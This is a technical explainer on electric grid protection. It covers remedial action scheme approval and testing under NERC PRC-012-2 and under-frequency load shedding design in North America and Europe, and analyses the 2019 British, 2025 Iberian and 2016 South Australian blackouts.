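Automatic generation control continuously adjusts the output of power plants, so its limits restrict how far and how fast it can change that output. Each participating unit has an upper and a lower output limit, usually set within its full operating range, and a maximum ramp rate in megawatts per minute. These limits protect the machinery and contain the effects of a wrong signal.

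WECC warns that automatic generation control could ramp generators up or down unnecessarily if it loses the measurements from a line to a neighbouring area. Suppose an area is delivering the 400 MW it has sold to a neighbour, and the measurement suddenly drops to zero. The software calculates a shortage of 400 MW and raises its plants' output. If ten units are each producing 250 MW, with an upper limit of 280 MW and a ramp limit of 5 MW per minute, the unwanted output grows by 50 MW per minute. It stops at 300 MW after six minutes, when every unit has reached its upper limit.

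The software can avoid most of this error by checking the data first. WECC suggests comparing measurements from both ends of a line. If they disagree, the software can switch to a backup measurement. If it has no reliable backup, it should suspend control and alert the dispatcher. The units then typically hold their last settings while their governors continue to respond to frequency.

Suspension is safe only for a while, because demand keeps changing. If it rises by 20 MW per minute, the area is 200 MW short after ten minutes unless dispatchers adjust the plants by hand.

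## Getting a remedial action scheme approved, tested and re-examined

The owner of the four-unit power station now has a design for a scheme that trips three units if one of the two lines opens while they are carrying a combined 1,200 MW. That is one unit more than necessary, in case one fails to trip. Either of two controllers can send the commands. The reliability coordinator has to approve the scheme before it goes into service, and it is then re-evaluated and tested regularly. To retire the scheme, the owner also needs approval and has to show that the grid will perform acceptably without it.

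### What the owner submits

The first requirement, R1, is that the owner sends the reliability coordinator the information on a standard checklist. For the four-unit scheme, this includes:

- maps and drawings that show where the scheme measures, decides and acts
- the events it responds to, the 700 MW arming threshold and the number of units it trips
- a summary of the studies behind those choices, with their dates and the grid conditions they covered
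- the detection logic and settings
- studies of a false operation and of a failed component
- an evaluation of how the scheme interacts with other schemes and with protection systems
- any planned changes to the grid that will affect the scheme
- the procedure for testing it

Some of the questions concern devices with more than one function, such as a modern relay that runs part of a scheme while also protecting a line. NERC expects the owner to explain how technicians isolate one function from the other and how the owner accounts for the scheme when updating the relay's firmware.

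If several companies own parts of a scheme, each is responsible for its own part, but they can submit jointly. In October 2025 FERC approved definitions that extend parts of PRC-012-2 to owners of smaller solar, wind and battery plants with a combined capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 MW), connected at 60 kilovolts or more. FERC (2025) put the number of such owners at 491 and estimated 40 hours of paperwork a year for each. The 491 include owners whose plants are not part of any scheme and who therefore have nothing to submit.

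### Who reviews it

Under R2, the reliability coordinator has four full calendar months to review the submission and reply in writing, unless it and the owner agree on a different schedule. Henneberg and Erwin suggest that a coordinator could meet three times a year and review several schemes at each meeting, or hold reviews by conference call as projects require.

The coordinator uses its own checklist to assess whether the scheme solves the problem it is meant to solve, acts fast enough, has the right arming conditions, and uses logic that matches each event to the correct action. It can request information on anything else that affects reliability. It can also invite other organisations to take part, but they have no say in the decision. NERC recommends a panel with expertise in planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment.

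Under R3, the owner must resolve any reliability issue the review finds before putting the scheme into service. Suppose the panel notices that both controllers at the four-unit station draw their power through the same fuse. If the fuse blows, the scheme has no working controller, so the owner has to supply them through separate circuits. The owner can propose a different remedy from the coordinator's, but the coordinator makes the final decision. NERC set no deadline for either side at this stage, reasoning that the owner wants its scheme in service and the coordinator knows what problems the grid will have without it.

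The original standards gave the reviews to NERC's regional bodies, whose main job is to audit companies and enforce the standards. According to Henneberg and Erwin, FERC saw a potential conflict of interest between the two roles. Partly in response, NERC gave the reviews to the reliability coordinator. It chose this reviewer for its wide view of the grid and to avoid the business relationships that can exist between scheme owners and planning coordinators.

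But the reliability coordinator depends heavily on the owner's studies. NERC does not insist on full copies of them if the summary is detailed enough to convince the coordinator, and PRC-012-2 does not require the coordinator to repeat the simulations. If the owner's model overestimates how long the four units can stay in step after a line opens, a reviewer who sees only a summary may not notice. The coordinator also concentrates on near-term operations. NERC acknowledges that the coordinator is less likely to know about long-range plans, which is why the owner has to list them. A determined reviewer can demand more evidence, so the protection the review gives depends on the people doing it.

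### The two failure tests

Both checklists include two tests of what happens when a single component of the scheme goes wrong. The first concerns a false operation. If one malfunctioning component could make the scheme act when it should not, the result must meet five conditions:

- the grid remains stable
- no cascading occurs
- no equipment exceeds its rating
- voltages settle within their limits
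- brief voltage swings stay within acceptable limits

NERC notes that the worst case is often when the scheme takes every action it is programmed to take. At the four-unit station, that means losing 900 MW while both lines are working normally.

An owner can pass this test by showing that the grid would withstand the false operation, or by designing the scheme so that no single malfunction can cause one, for example with two-out-of-three voting. The previous version of the standard did not limit the test to single malfunctions. The drafters added that limit to give credit for designs like this. As a result, the test does not cover an error that affects all the controllers at once, such as an engineer loading the same wrong setting into each one.

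The second test concerns a failure to operate. If one component fails when the scheme is needed, the grid must still meet the performance requirements for the event the scheme was built to handle. Automatic arming counts as part of the scheme for this purpose. The table applies both tests to the four-unit station at full output.

| Component | If it malfunctions with both lines in service | If it fails when a line opens |
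|---|---|---|
| One of the two controllers | It can trip 900 MW, so studies must show that the grid can withstand the loss | The other controller trips the units |
| The only sensor on a line | It can report an open line and cause a 900 MW trip, unless the scheme checks a second measurement | The scheme does not act and the units fall out of step, so the owner must add a second sensor |
| The only flow measurement used for arming | A reading that is too high arms the scheme early but trips nothing | A reading that is too low leaves the scheme unarmed, so the owner must add a second measurement |
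| The trip circuit of one unit | It trips 300 MW | The other two units trip, which leaves 600 MW on a line that can carry 700 MW |

The requirements for the second test come from the planning standard TPL-001-4 or its successor, and they depend on how likely the event is. FERC's *Transmission Planning Reliability Standard TPL-001-5* (2020), the order approving the successor, distinguishes planning events from extreme events, which are rarer but could cause cascading. The planner must develop a plan to correct any performance problem that its studies reveal for a planning event, but only has to analyse the effects of an extreme event and what might reduce them.

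A scheme built for an extreme event does not need redundancy to pass the second test, because no performance requirements apply to such events. It still has to pass the first test, which is reasonable because the extreme event may never happen but a faulty component could trip the scheme on any day. Henneberg and Erwin say the rule encourages owners of such schemes to invest in voting rather than duplicate equipment.

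Limited impact schemes are exempt from both tests, so their owners do not have to show that the scheme can tolerate a failed component. The schemes still need the reliability coordinator's approval, and the planning coordinator re-evaluates them. NERC argues that meeting the tests would make these schemes more complicated with little or no benefit to the grid.

### What FERC approved

FERC had questions about this exemption before it approved the standard. In its proposed rule, *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), FERC asked for comments on whether "limited impact" should become a defined term in NERC's glossary. It also proposed to clarify that nothing in PRC-012-2 would weaken the planning standard or its 75 MW cap. NERC replied by urging FERC to approve the standard without directing changes, according to Balch & Bingham's *NERC Submits Comments in Response to Remedial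 Action Schemes NOPR* (2017).

In NYISO's *Joint Comments of New York Independent System Operator, Independent Electricity System Operator* (2017), the grid operators of New York, New England, Ontario and Texas also supported the draft. They saw no need for a glossary entry because no other standard used the term. They warned that making New England's existing limited impact schemes fully redundant would add costs without a matching gain in reliability, though they gave no figures.

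The four operators argued that the planning standard needed no clarification. Planners already assume that every remedial action scheme operates correctly, and they must keep load losses below the cap when it does. The limited impact designation therefore changes nothing in the planning studies. This answers FERC's question well, but it exposes a gap. If planning studies assume that schemes work, and limited impact schemes are exempt from the failure tests, then the main safeguard against a failed component is the designation, which allows some local overloads.

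FERC approved PRC-012-2 in Order No. 837 on 20 September 2017. It also accepted NERC's proposed penalty classifications, implementation plan and effective date (Troutman Pepper Locke, *FERC Issues Final Rules And NOPR To Enhance Bulk Electric System Resilience*, 2017). The approved standard kept the limited impact class and its exemptions, and defined the class in a footnote.

### Re-evaluation every five years

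A scheme can become unsuitable even if nobody changes it. The owner in the earlier example needs to disconnect 300 MW of customers and arms four blocks of 100 MW in case one fails. If customers install solar panels and each block falls to 80 MW, a failure of one block leaves three that disconnect only 240 MW, and the scheme no longer passes the second failure test. If demand grows and each block reaches 130 MW, a false operation disconnects 520 MW instead of 400 MW, and the scheme may no longer pass the first.

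R4 therefore requires the planning coordinator to evaluate each scheme at least once every five full calendar years. The coordinator checks that the scheme still solves the original problem, does not interfere with other schemes or protection systems, and still passes both failure tests. For a limited impact scheme, it checks instead that the designation is still justified. The coordinator may conclude that the scheme is fine, needs changes or can be retired. If the coordinator finds a deficiency, the owner has six months to submit a corrective action plan.

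The evaluation is a modelling exercise and does not include another inspection of the equipment, because the original review and the functional tests cover that. For a new scheme, it may be the first time anyone other than the owner models the scheme in detail, and it may come up to five years after approval. The planning coordinator is well placed to do this work, but NERC gave the initial review to someone else because organisations such as the planning coordinator have business ties to owners.

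NERC chose the five-year interval to match similar requirements in other standards, not because of evidence about how quickly schemes become outdated. The planning coordinator can evaluate a scheme sooner if the grid changes materially, but PRC-012-2 does not require it to.

### Testing the whole scheme

Under R8, the owner must carry out a functional test at least every six full calendar years, or every twelve for a limited impact scheme. The test uses the settings and logic in service. It checks that the scheme detects grid conditions, processes them correctly and takes the right action within the expected time.

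The functional test differs from maintenance under another standard, PRC-005, which covers individual components such as relays and batteries. At the four-unit station, a technician working under PRC-005 checks that a relay measures the flow on a line accurately. The functional test checks that the reading reaches the controller, that the controller's logic selects three units to trip and that it sends the correct commands. Controllers are often general-purpose industrial computers, which PRC-005 does not cover, so without R8 owners could maintain every relay perfectly and never test the controller. An older standard, PRC-017-1, also requires owners to have a maintenance and testing programme for their schemes. Henneberg and Erwin described PRC-017 as already scheduled for retirement, but FERC still listed PRC-017-1 among owners' obligations in December 2025.

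The most realistic test would be to open a line at full output and see whether three units trip, but this would take 900 MW off the grid and endanger it if the scheme failed. NERC therefore lets owners test a scheme in segments. One test could feed a false "line open" signal into the controllers with their outputs blocked and record which units they select. Another could send a trip command to each unit when it is already due to shut down. Together, the segments need to cover the whole scheme, and the six-year limit between tests applies to each segment separately.

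A correct operation in a real event also counts as a test, but only of the segments that operated. Suppose the owner tests everything in one year, and three years later the first line opens and the scheme correctly trips units 1, 2 and 3. The six-year period restarts for the first line's sensors and for the trip circuits of those three units. The second line's sensors and the trip circuit of unit 4 did not operate, so the owner still has to test them within six years of the original test. Either controller can trip the units alone, so a correct trip doesn't show that both worked. The owner can count both as tested only if it has records showing that both sent the command.

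An owner does not have to report a successful test to the reliability coordinator. If a segment fails, other NERC standards require the owner to notify the transmission operator, which informs the reliability coordinator.

### How long a fault can stay hidden

These intervals are much longer than the annual or bi-annual ones some regions used before. NERC says they balance the cost of testing against the risk that an undiscovered fault will make a scheme operate wrongly, and it acknowledges that longer intervals increase that risk.

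Suppose a controller has a probability p each year, such as 1%, of developing a fault that nobody notices until the next test, and the tests are T years apart. On average, the fault begins halfway through the interval, so the controller is out of action for about pT/2 of the time. If two such controllers fail independently and the owner tests them together, both are out of action at once for about (pT)²/3 of the time.

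| Time between tests | One controller out of action | Both of two controllers out of action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 6 years | 3% | 0.12% |
| 12 years | 6% | 0.48% |

A pair of duplicate controllers tested every six years is unavailable less often than a single controller tested every year. Limited impact schemes, however, can have both a single controller and a twelve-year test interval. In this example, such a scheme would be unavailable 6% of the time, 50 times as often as a duplicated scheme tested every six years.

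The calculation applies only to faults that nobody notices. Modern controllers raise alarms for many of their own failures, and NERC expects operators to be able to see whether a scheme is available. Alarms are less likely to reveal a mistake in the logic or a setting that someone changed and forgot to restore, which is a good reason to test the whole scheme.

The first test interval began on 1 January 2021, when PRC-012-2 took effect. It runs until the end of 2026 for existing schemes without the limited impact designation, and until the end of 2032 for limited impact schemes.

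### Interactions among many schemes

When the four-unit scheme trips 900 MW, power from other plants has to replace it. Some of that power may flow through a neighbouring area and overload a line there, which could set off another scheme. NERC also gives the example of a scheme that reconfigures the grid, which changes how much current flows into a short circuit, so relays set for the old configuration may not respond properly.

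The owner, the reliability coordinator and the planning coordinator all have to consider such interactions, but doing so thoroughly is difficult. The 282 schemes that Henneberg and Erwin counted in the west form 39,621 possible pairs. In most pairs the schemes are too far apart to affect each other, but someone has to work out which ones could. PRC-012-2 only requires checking whether a scheme avoids "adverse interactions" and does not define adverse, whereas the first failure test has five specific conditions.

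R9 requires each reliability coordinator to update its database of schemes at least once a year. A neighbouring company could use the database to learn what triggers the four-unit scheme, what it does, why the owner installed it and whom to contact. The database does not have to include detailed settings or models, so the neighbour could see that a conflict is possible but would need the owner's help to study it.

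Both failure tests consider one scheme at a time, and according to the four grid operators, planning studies assume that every scheme operates correctly. So neither the tests nor the studies require anyone to examine a disturbance in which two schemes go wrong.

### Auditing and revising the standard

Auditors who check compliance with PRC-012-2 rely largely on dated reports, checklists and correspondence. The severity of a violation depends mostly on whether the work was late or incomplete. A functional test that is up to 30 days late is a violation at the lowest severity level, and one that is more than 90 days late is at the highest. A planning coordinator that skips a required part of an evaluation also commits a violation. No severity level covers a study that is complete and on time but reaches the wrong conclusion. An audit can establish that a review took place, but it is less likely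 to show whether the review was done well.

NERC was not revising PRC-012-2 in August 2026, according to its draft *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026). It had a project to change PRC-005-6, the component maintenance standard, but proposed to reconsider it under a new process for selecting projects, which it expected to have fully in place in the second half of 2027. It was also deferring the ten-year review of PRC-005-6, partly because, it said, none of the standards due for review was part of an active project. However, the same plan lists the PRC-005-6 project among 25 active ones. PRC-012-2 took effect in 2021, so its ten-year review would not be due until about 2031.

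## Designing and checking under-frequency load shedding

Under-frequency load shedding has its own standard and falls outside PRC-012-2 and its reviews. Planners cannot list the events that will trigger it, so they choose settings that should work for any generation shortage up to a certain size.

### What the planner has to choose

Planners decide how much load to disconnect in total, at which frequencies, in how many blocks and how quickly. The total has to cover the worst shortage the grid should survive. The first block has to disconnect at a frequency below those reached in ordinary disturbances, or customers will lose power when reserves could have handled the problem. The last block has to disconnect before power plants start disconnecting themselves.

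The size of the blocks is a compromise between matching the lost generation closely and keeping the thresholds far enough apart. Suppose a grid with 10,000 MW of load has a single block of 2,800 MW. If it loses 800 MW of generation and frequency reaches the threshold, the relays shed the whole block, which leaves a surplus of 2,000 MW, and frequency rises faster than it fell. Ten blocks of 280 MW could match the loss more closely, but their thresholds would have to be close together, so in a severe shortage frequency would pass several of them before the first breaker opened.

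Choosing the relay's speed involves a similar compromise. Every delay lets frequency fall further, but a relay that reacts instantly may falsely detect low frequency when a short circuit distorts the voltage.

### How fast frequency falls

Frequency at first falls at a rate of f0 × ΔP / (2E), where f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the shortage of generation and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. The machines make up the shortage from this stored energy, which is proportional to the square of the frequency. Losing 2% of the energy therefore lowers frequency by about 1%, which is why the formula divides by 2.

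Engineers usually write E as H × S. S is the combined rating of the machines in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which their stored energy could supply that rated output. This gives the standard formula:

initial rate of fall = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

An island is a part of the grid that has separated from the rest. In a 60 Hz island with 10,000 MVA of machines, customers might draw 10,000 MW while plants produce only 8,000 MW, a deficit of 2,000 MW. If the inertia constant H is 4 seconds, frequency at first falls by 60 × 2,000 / (2 × 4 × 10,000), or 1.5 Hz per second. If inverter-based resources that contribute no inertia replace half of the machines, H for the whole fleet drops to 2 seconds and the rate doubles to 3 Hz per second. In South Australia's 2016 blackout, frequency fell too fast for load shedding to stop the decline.

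The formula gives only the initial rate. As frequency drops, governors raise the output of any plant with spare capacity and motors draw slightly less power, so the fall slows.

### Running the first stages

Suppose the island has four blocks of 700 MW, each 7% of its load, with thresholds at 59.3, 59.0, 58.7 and 58.4 Hz. A relay takes 0.15 seconds to confirm that frequency is below its threshold, and the breaker takes another 0.10 seconds to open. The table leaves out governors and the change in demand, so it shows a worse fall in frequency than a full simulation would.

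| | H = 4 seconds | H = 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency reaches 59.3 Hz | 0.47 s | 0.23 s |
| Block 1 disconnects | 0.72 s, at 58.93 Hz | 0.48 s, at 58.55 Hz |
| Block 2 disconnects | 0.92 s, at 58.73 Hz | 0.58 s, at 58.36 Hz |
| Block 3 disconnects | 1.23 s, at 58.59 Hz | 0.68 s, at 58.27 Hz |
| Block 4 disconnects | Never | 0.81 s, at 58.28 Hz |
| Total load shed | 2,100 MW | 2,800 MW |
| Surplus afterwards | 100 MW | 800 MW |

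With H at 4 seconds, the programme works well. The first two blocks reduce the deficit to 600 MW, the third turns it into a small surplus, and frequency stops falling at 58.59 Hz.

With H at 2 seconds, frequency has already passed three thresholds when the first block disconnects, and it passes the fourth before the second block disconnects. Three blocks are enough to end the shortage, but the fourth relay measures only frequency, which is still below 58.4 Hz, so it trips another 700 MW. The surplus raises frequency by 1.2 Hz per second. If the plants did not reduce their output, frequency would pass 60 Hz after about 1.4 seconds and reach 60.7 Hz after about 2 seconds. Plants may then disconnect because frequency is too high, which would leave the island short of power again with fewer blocks left to shed.

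Faster equipment would solve this particular problem. With a total delay of 0.10 seconds instead of 0.25, the low-inertia island's frequency would fall no lower than 58.61 Hz, and its fourth block of load would stay connected.

### The North American rule

NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* (standard PRC-006-5) assigns the design work to the planning coordinator. The first step is to identify where islands could form, because an area that is well supplied as part of a large grid may be badly short of power on its own. The coordinator must document criteria for identifying possible islands, based on past events and studies. The 2011 separation of San Diego is the kind of event it would consider. The coordinator must also include any area that a relay scheme or remedial action scheme would deliberately detach, and one large island covering the whole region or interconnection.

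The programme has to work in simulations of each island for an imbalance of up to 25%, where imbalance is load minus generation, divided by load. The four-block example, with 8,000 MW of generation for 10,000 MW of load, has an imbalance of 20%. Simulated frequency has to stay above a lower curve and below an upper curve, which limits overshoot, for 60 seconds or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz.

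The voltage limit applies to the ratio of voltage to frequency, each as a fraction of normal, at larger generators and their transformers. A high ratio pushes too much magnetic flux through their iron cores and overheats them. The ratio may exceed 1.18 for no more than two seconds in total and 1.10 for no more than 45 seconds. At 115% of normal voltage and 58.2 Hz (97% of normal frequency), the ratio is 1.19. Shedding load can cause voltages this high, so the coordinator may require transmission owners to switch capacitors, lines and reactors automatically as part of the programme.

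The coordinator must repeat the simulation at least once every five years and must model generators that trip earlier than a reference curve allows. For example, in the island with H at 4 seconds, a 500 MW plant that trips at 58.6 Hz would disconnect just before frequency stopped falling. The surplus of 100 MW would become a shortage of 400 MW, and the scheme would have to shed the fourth block too.

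Utilities then have to provide the load shedding that the programme assigns to them. NERC grades violations of this requirement by how much load is missing, whereas most violations of PRC-012-2 concern late or missing paperwork. A utility that provides at least 95% of its share, but not all of it, commits a violation at the lowest severity level, and one that provides less than 85% commits a violation at the highest.

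If part of the grid separates and its frequency falls below the first threshold, the coordinator has one year to assess how well the equipment and the programme performed. If it finds deficiencies, it must reassess the design within two years of the event. A programme that then fails to meet the frequency or voltage limits needs a corrective action plan within the same two years.

Planners in Quebec simulate specific extreme events, such as the loss of an entire power station or of every line on a shared route, instead of a 25% imbalance. Frequency there is also allowed to settle as low as 59.0 Hz. According to the explanation in PRC-006-5, a 59.3 Hz limit would cause frequent load shedding without making the grid more reliable.

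The planning coordinator both designs and simulates the programme, and nobody outside the planning organisations has to approve it before it takes effect. Coordinators that share an island have to coordinate their designs. Each coordinator also has to answer written comments from utilities, but can reject them if it gives reasons. These checks are weaker than the reliability coordinator's review of a remedial action scheme.

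### The European rule

The EU's network code on emergencies and restoration (European Commission, 2017) instead prescribes much of the design. Before any customers lose power, plants that can respond to low frequency should raise their output if frequency is falling slowly enough to allow this. Storage that is drawing power, such as a pumped hydro station filling its upper reservoir, must switch to generating or disconnect. Article 15 then requires each grid operator to disconnect demand in steps between starting and final frequency levels.

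The annex to the code, *Automatic low frequency demand disconnection scheme characteristics* (2020), sets the starting level for continental Europe at 49 Hz, with 5% of national load to be disconnected. The starting level is 48.8 Hz and 5% in Great Britain, and 48.85 Hz and 6% in Ireland. In continental Europe, the scheme should have disconnected half of the load by the final level of 48 Hz. There must be at least six steps, none larger than 10% of load.

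The target follows a straight line between the two levels. At 48.6 Hz, four-tenths of the way down, the target is 5 + 0.4 × 45, or 23% of load. Operators may miss it by up to 7 percentage points either way, so at that frequency a country with 30,000 MW of load should have disconnected between 4,800 and 9,000 MW.

These percentages refer to netted demand, which is what customers on a circuit consume minus what generators on the same circuit produce. A step counts only if it disconnects some netted demand, so an operator cannot meet the minimum number of steps with circuits whose solar panels supply all their customers. Australian regulators also face the problem of such circuits.

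Article 15 prohibits deliberate delay beyond the time that relays and breakers need to operate. It requires operators to disconnect as few generators as possible, especially those that provide inertia, and to reduce the risk that load shedding pushes power flows or voltages outside their limits. A local distribution company that cannot meet both of these requirements can propose which one should apply, and the grid operator decides after a joint cost-benefit analysis.

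Operators may also add relays that respond to how fast frequency is falling. These can act before frequency reaches 49 Hz, which would help the low-inertia island in the example. The operator must explain the relays to the national regulator within 30 days of installing them. Article 50 of the code, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), requires distribution companies to update their information on load shedding every year.

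### Judging by results or by settings

NERC specifies the result and leaves the settings to the planner, while the EU specifies most of the settings. Both approaches can miss the effect of inertia, as the four-block island shows. If the deficit rises to 2,500 MW, which is NERC's 25%, frequency stops falling at 58.33 Hz when H is 4 seconds and at 57.97 Hz when H is 2 seconds. If plants start to disconnect at 58 Hz, the same settings work in the first case and fail in the second.

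An inspector who checks only the settings would judge both islands the same. A simulation can show the difference, but only if the planner assumes low enough inertia. PRC-006-5 specifies the size of the imbalance but not the inertia. Inertia can vary within a day as plants start and stop, so a result calculated for a weekday evening may not hold on a sunny Sunday.

Settings are much easier to check, because an inspector can compare a list of relays with the annex without using a model of the grid or trusting whoever built it. Common settings also suit a grid that crosses many borders. If every country disconnects a similar share of its load at the same frequency, the countries share the burden, and power flows between them change less than if one country did all the shedding.

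In practice, both approaches involve results and settings. NERC's planning coordinator turns the required result into settings, and utilities are then responsible only for those settings. European operators also have to consider results, because under the code no measure in a system defence plan may itself lead to an emergency or a blackout.

### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

Great Britain's load shedding operated on 9 August 2019 in the kind of event it was designed for. Lightning struck a transmission line north of London, and an offshore wind farm, a gas-fired power station and many small generators disconnected. The grid lost about 1,900 MW of generation, and the operator had only about 1,000 MW of fast reserve. Frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and the first stage of load shedding disconnected about 1.1 million customers. Frequency then stopped falling and returned to normal within about five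 minutes, and none of the later stages operated.

The first stage should have disconnected 5% of demand, or roughly 1,450 MW out of about 29,000 MW. The relays disconnected only about 930 MW, which was just over 3% of demand and 64% of the planned amount. NERC would class the same percentage shortfall by a North American utility as a violation at the highest severity level. Results differ from plans partly because the load on a circuit changes with the hour and the season, and so does the output of the small generators connected to it.

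The shortfall did not matter much that afternoon because reserves were also responding. It could have mattered in a larger shortage, because frequency would have kept falling and later stages would have had to make up the difference.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout began as a voltage problem. Many Spanish wind and solar plants operated at a fixed power factor, so the amount of reactive power they absorbed depended on their output. Reactive power sustains electric and magnetic fields in an alternating-current system without delivering net energy, and absorbing it lowers the local voltage. When one of these plants reduced its output or disconnected, it absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose.

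*Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by Spain's grid operator Red Eléctrica, reports that the generation that tripped in Granada had been absorbing 165 megavolt-amperes of reactive power. After the trip, the voltage on the 400 kV grid rose from below 418 kV to 424 kV. Each such rise made the next plant's overvoltage relay more likely to trip.

Frequency became a problem only at the end. After losing a few thousand megawatts of generation, the peninsula fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and its frequency dropped from 49.5 to 48.0 Hz in less than two seconds. According to Red Eléctrica, the scheme disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at pumped hydro stations when frequency reached 49.5 Hz and another 588 MW at 49.3 Hz. Spain's six stages for disconnecting ordinary customers started at 49.0 Hz and were 0.2 Hz apart, and frequency passed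 all six thresholds in about a second and a half. These stages disconnected about 1,402 MW of customers connected directly to the transmission grid. Including the pumps, the scheme disconnected almost 4,000 MW, not counting customers on local networks.

Portugal also disconnected pumps, industrial customers and local load, according to the section of the European investigators' final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

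In a simple shortage, shedding that much load would have helped a lot. Here it also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power instead of consuming it. Red Eléctrica says this spread the voltage problem from the south, where most of the early trips had been, to the northern half of the country. If disconnecting 700 MW of load causes a 900 MW power station to trip on overvoltage, the shortage grows by 200 MW. Meanwhile, a direct-current link kept exporting 1,000 MW to France because it was set to a constant output, and this cancelled out about a quarter of those 4,000 MW.

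Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, reproduced this mechanism on a test grid with 2,000 nodes. After the simulated area separated from its neighbours, six stages of load shedding disconnected 6.6 GW in half a second. Voltages at the renewable plants rose to 131% of normal, and overvoltage tripped the ten plants still running and eight conventional generators. In another run, where the renewable plants had no overvoltage relays, the area still separated, but much later, and it survived as an island.

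They also tested what happens when a single large load disconnects while voltages are already high. In 18 of 32 cases, at least one plant's voltage reached the level at which its relay starts to operate. The test grid is not a model of Spain's, and its generation tripped faster than Spain's did, but the results still support Red Eléctrica's view that load shedding can spread an overvoltage. Support from uninvolved researchers is useful because Red Eléctrica was responsible for running the grid and has an interest in how people explain the blackout.

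More inertia would not have solved the problem. The grid had more of it that day than ENTSO-E recommends, according to a press release from Red Eléctrica (2025). Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that in the European investigators' simulations, Spain and Portugal fell out of step even with higher inertia. Slowing the fall in frequency gives the relays in the four-block island time to correct the shortage, but in Spain it would have given them more time to shed load, which raised the voltage.

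According to Power Magazine, the investigators found that the load shedding schemes in both countries had performed as the rules required. An inspector who checked the settings beforehand would therefore have found nothing wrong. NERC's simulation might not have revealed the danger either. It includes a voltage limit, but it starts from a shortage of generation, and PRC-006-5 does not require planners to assume that voltages are already high. Article 15 addresses this danger more directly by requiring operators to limit the risk of voltage deviations, but it does not specify how they should test for it.

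The European scale for classifying grid incidents was designed for slower events. It counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, but voltage in Spain was above 110% of normal for 16 seconds, according to the extract in *Informe final sobre el apagón*. The event was therefore not classified as a high-voltage incident in either of the two countries it blacked out.

### What the investigators recommended

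The final report recommends changes both to load shedding and to the voltage control that should make it unnecessary. Power Magazine lists several that affect system defence plans:

- Relays should not disconnect a circuit that is sending power back to the grid, because that would remove generation.
- Grid operators should be able to see power flows and small generators in real time, down to individual local circuits.
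- Grid operators, distribution companies and power producers should hold regular joint drills and be able to supply standardised data within 24 hours of a major event.
- Defence plans should detect and respond to rapid changes in voltage.

The report also recommends automatic switching for shunt reactors, which Spanish operators had to connect by hand. PRC-006-5 already lets North American planners require this as part of a load shedding programme. But the switching would have to be very fast to keep up with six stages of load shedding in a second and a half, so it would help more if it acted during the earlier rise in voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) says the technology for the recommended solutions is already available.

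The recommendations are voluntary, and the investigators have no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them. North American rules are stricter. After an event, the planning coordinator must assess what happened and reconsider the design if it finds deficiencies. But it only has to produce a corrective action plan if the programme fails the simulation of a generation shortage. A programme that made an overvoltage worse in a real event could therefore pass the simulation afterwards and remain unchanged.

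## Australia's emergency frequency control schemes and protected events

South Australia's load shedding was too slow to prevent a statewide blackout on 28 September 2016. Australia now tries to act before the state separates from the rest of the grid, and has a formal procedure for deciding whether preparing for a rare failure is worth the cost.

### The blackout of 28 September 2016

Shortly after 4 pm that day, South Australia was using 1,826 MW. Wind farms supplied 883 MW, gas plants 330 MW and two links to Victoria the remaining 613 MW. About 500 MW of the imports came over the Heywood interconnector, a double-circuit line.

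According to AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), tornadoes damaged three transmission lines, and the voltage dipped six times within two minutes. The wind turbines stayed connected through each dip, but most had a setting that cut their output after a certain number of dips. Nine wind farms lost 456 MW of output in less than seven seconds. AEMO had not known about the setting, which was missing from its simulation models.

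Extra power flowed in from Victoria to fill the gap. As the flow on the Heywood interconnector reached about 890 MW, South Australia fell out of step with the other states, and a relay correctly opened the interconnector. The state had lost about half its supply, and its frequency fell by about 6 Hz per second.

Load shedding was set to start at 49 Hz and finish by 47.5 Hz. Frequency falling at 6 Hz per second crosses that range in a quarter of a second, and the relays and breakers needed 0.15 to 0.25 seconds to disconnect a block. Frequency fell below 47 Hz, where generators no longer have to stay connected, and the remaining plants tripped. About 850,000 customers lost power.

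The relays could not have started earlier because they measured only frequency, and the rest of the grid held South Australia's frequency above 49 Hz while the interconnector was closed.

Load shedding had prevented a statewide blackout in three similar separations. The table applies the formula for the initial fall in frequency to AEMO's figures for all four separations.

| Date | Energy stored in spinning machines (megawatt-seconds) | Peak flow on the interconnector | Calculated rate of fall | Load shedding |
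|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 1999 | 10,693 | 950 MW | 2.2 Hz per second | Sufficient |
| 8 March 2004 | 7,617 | 825 MW | 2.7 Hz per second | Sufficient |
| 14 March 2005 | 11,127 | 900 MW | 2.0 Hz per second | Sufficient |
| 28 September 2016 | 3,000 | 890 MW | 7.4 Hz per second | Insufficient |

The state lost a similar amount of power each time, but in 2016 it had far fewer conventional generators running. The formula ignores any response from customers' equipment or the remaining plants, so its result for 2016 is higher than AEMO's figure of about 6 Hz per second. In AEMO's simulations, load shedding could cope with frequency falling at up to 3 Hz per second and was very unlikely to work above 4 Hz per second.

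AEMO also simulated much faster load shedding after the separation and found that it would not have prevented the state's blackout. Disconnecting that much load would have raised the voltage enough to trip generators. To prevent the blackout, a scheme would have had to act before the interconnector opened.

### Acting before the state separates

AEMO simulated a scheme of this kind that compared the voltage phase angles at Heywood and at Para, near Adelaide. The larger the difference, the closer the two parts of the grid are to falling out of step, which engineers generally take to happen at 90 degrees. When the difference reached 60 degrees, the scheme shed 600 MW in three blocks, 100 milliseconds apart. The interconnector stayed connected, but high voltage still caused several wind farms and a gas plant to disconnect.

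In August 2017, AEMO's *2017 Power System Frequency Risk Review* (2017) recommended an interim scheme. Bones (2021), in *Insights from 2016 South Australian blackout*, describes the System Integrity Protection Scheme that the state had by then. It looks for conditions that could make South Australia fall out of step with Victoria and responds in three stages:

1. Batteries inject power.
2. If that is not enough, the scheme disconnects about 200 MW of customers.
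3. If the state falls out of step anyway, the scheme opens the interconnector.

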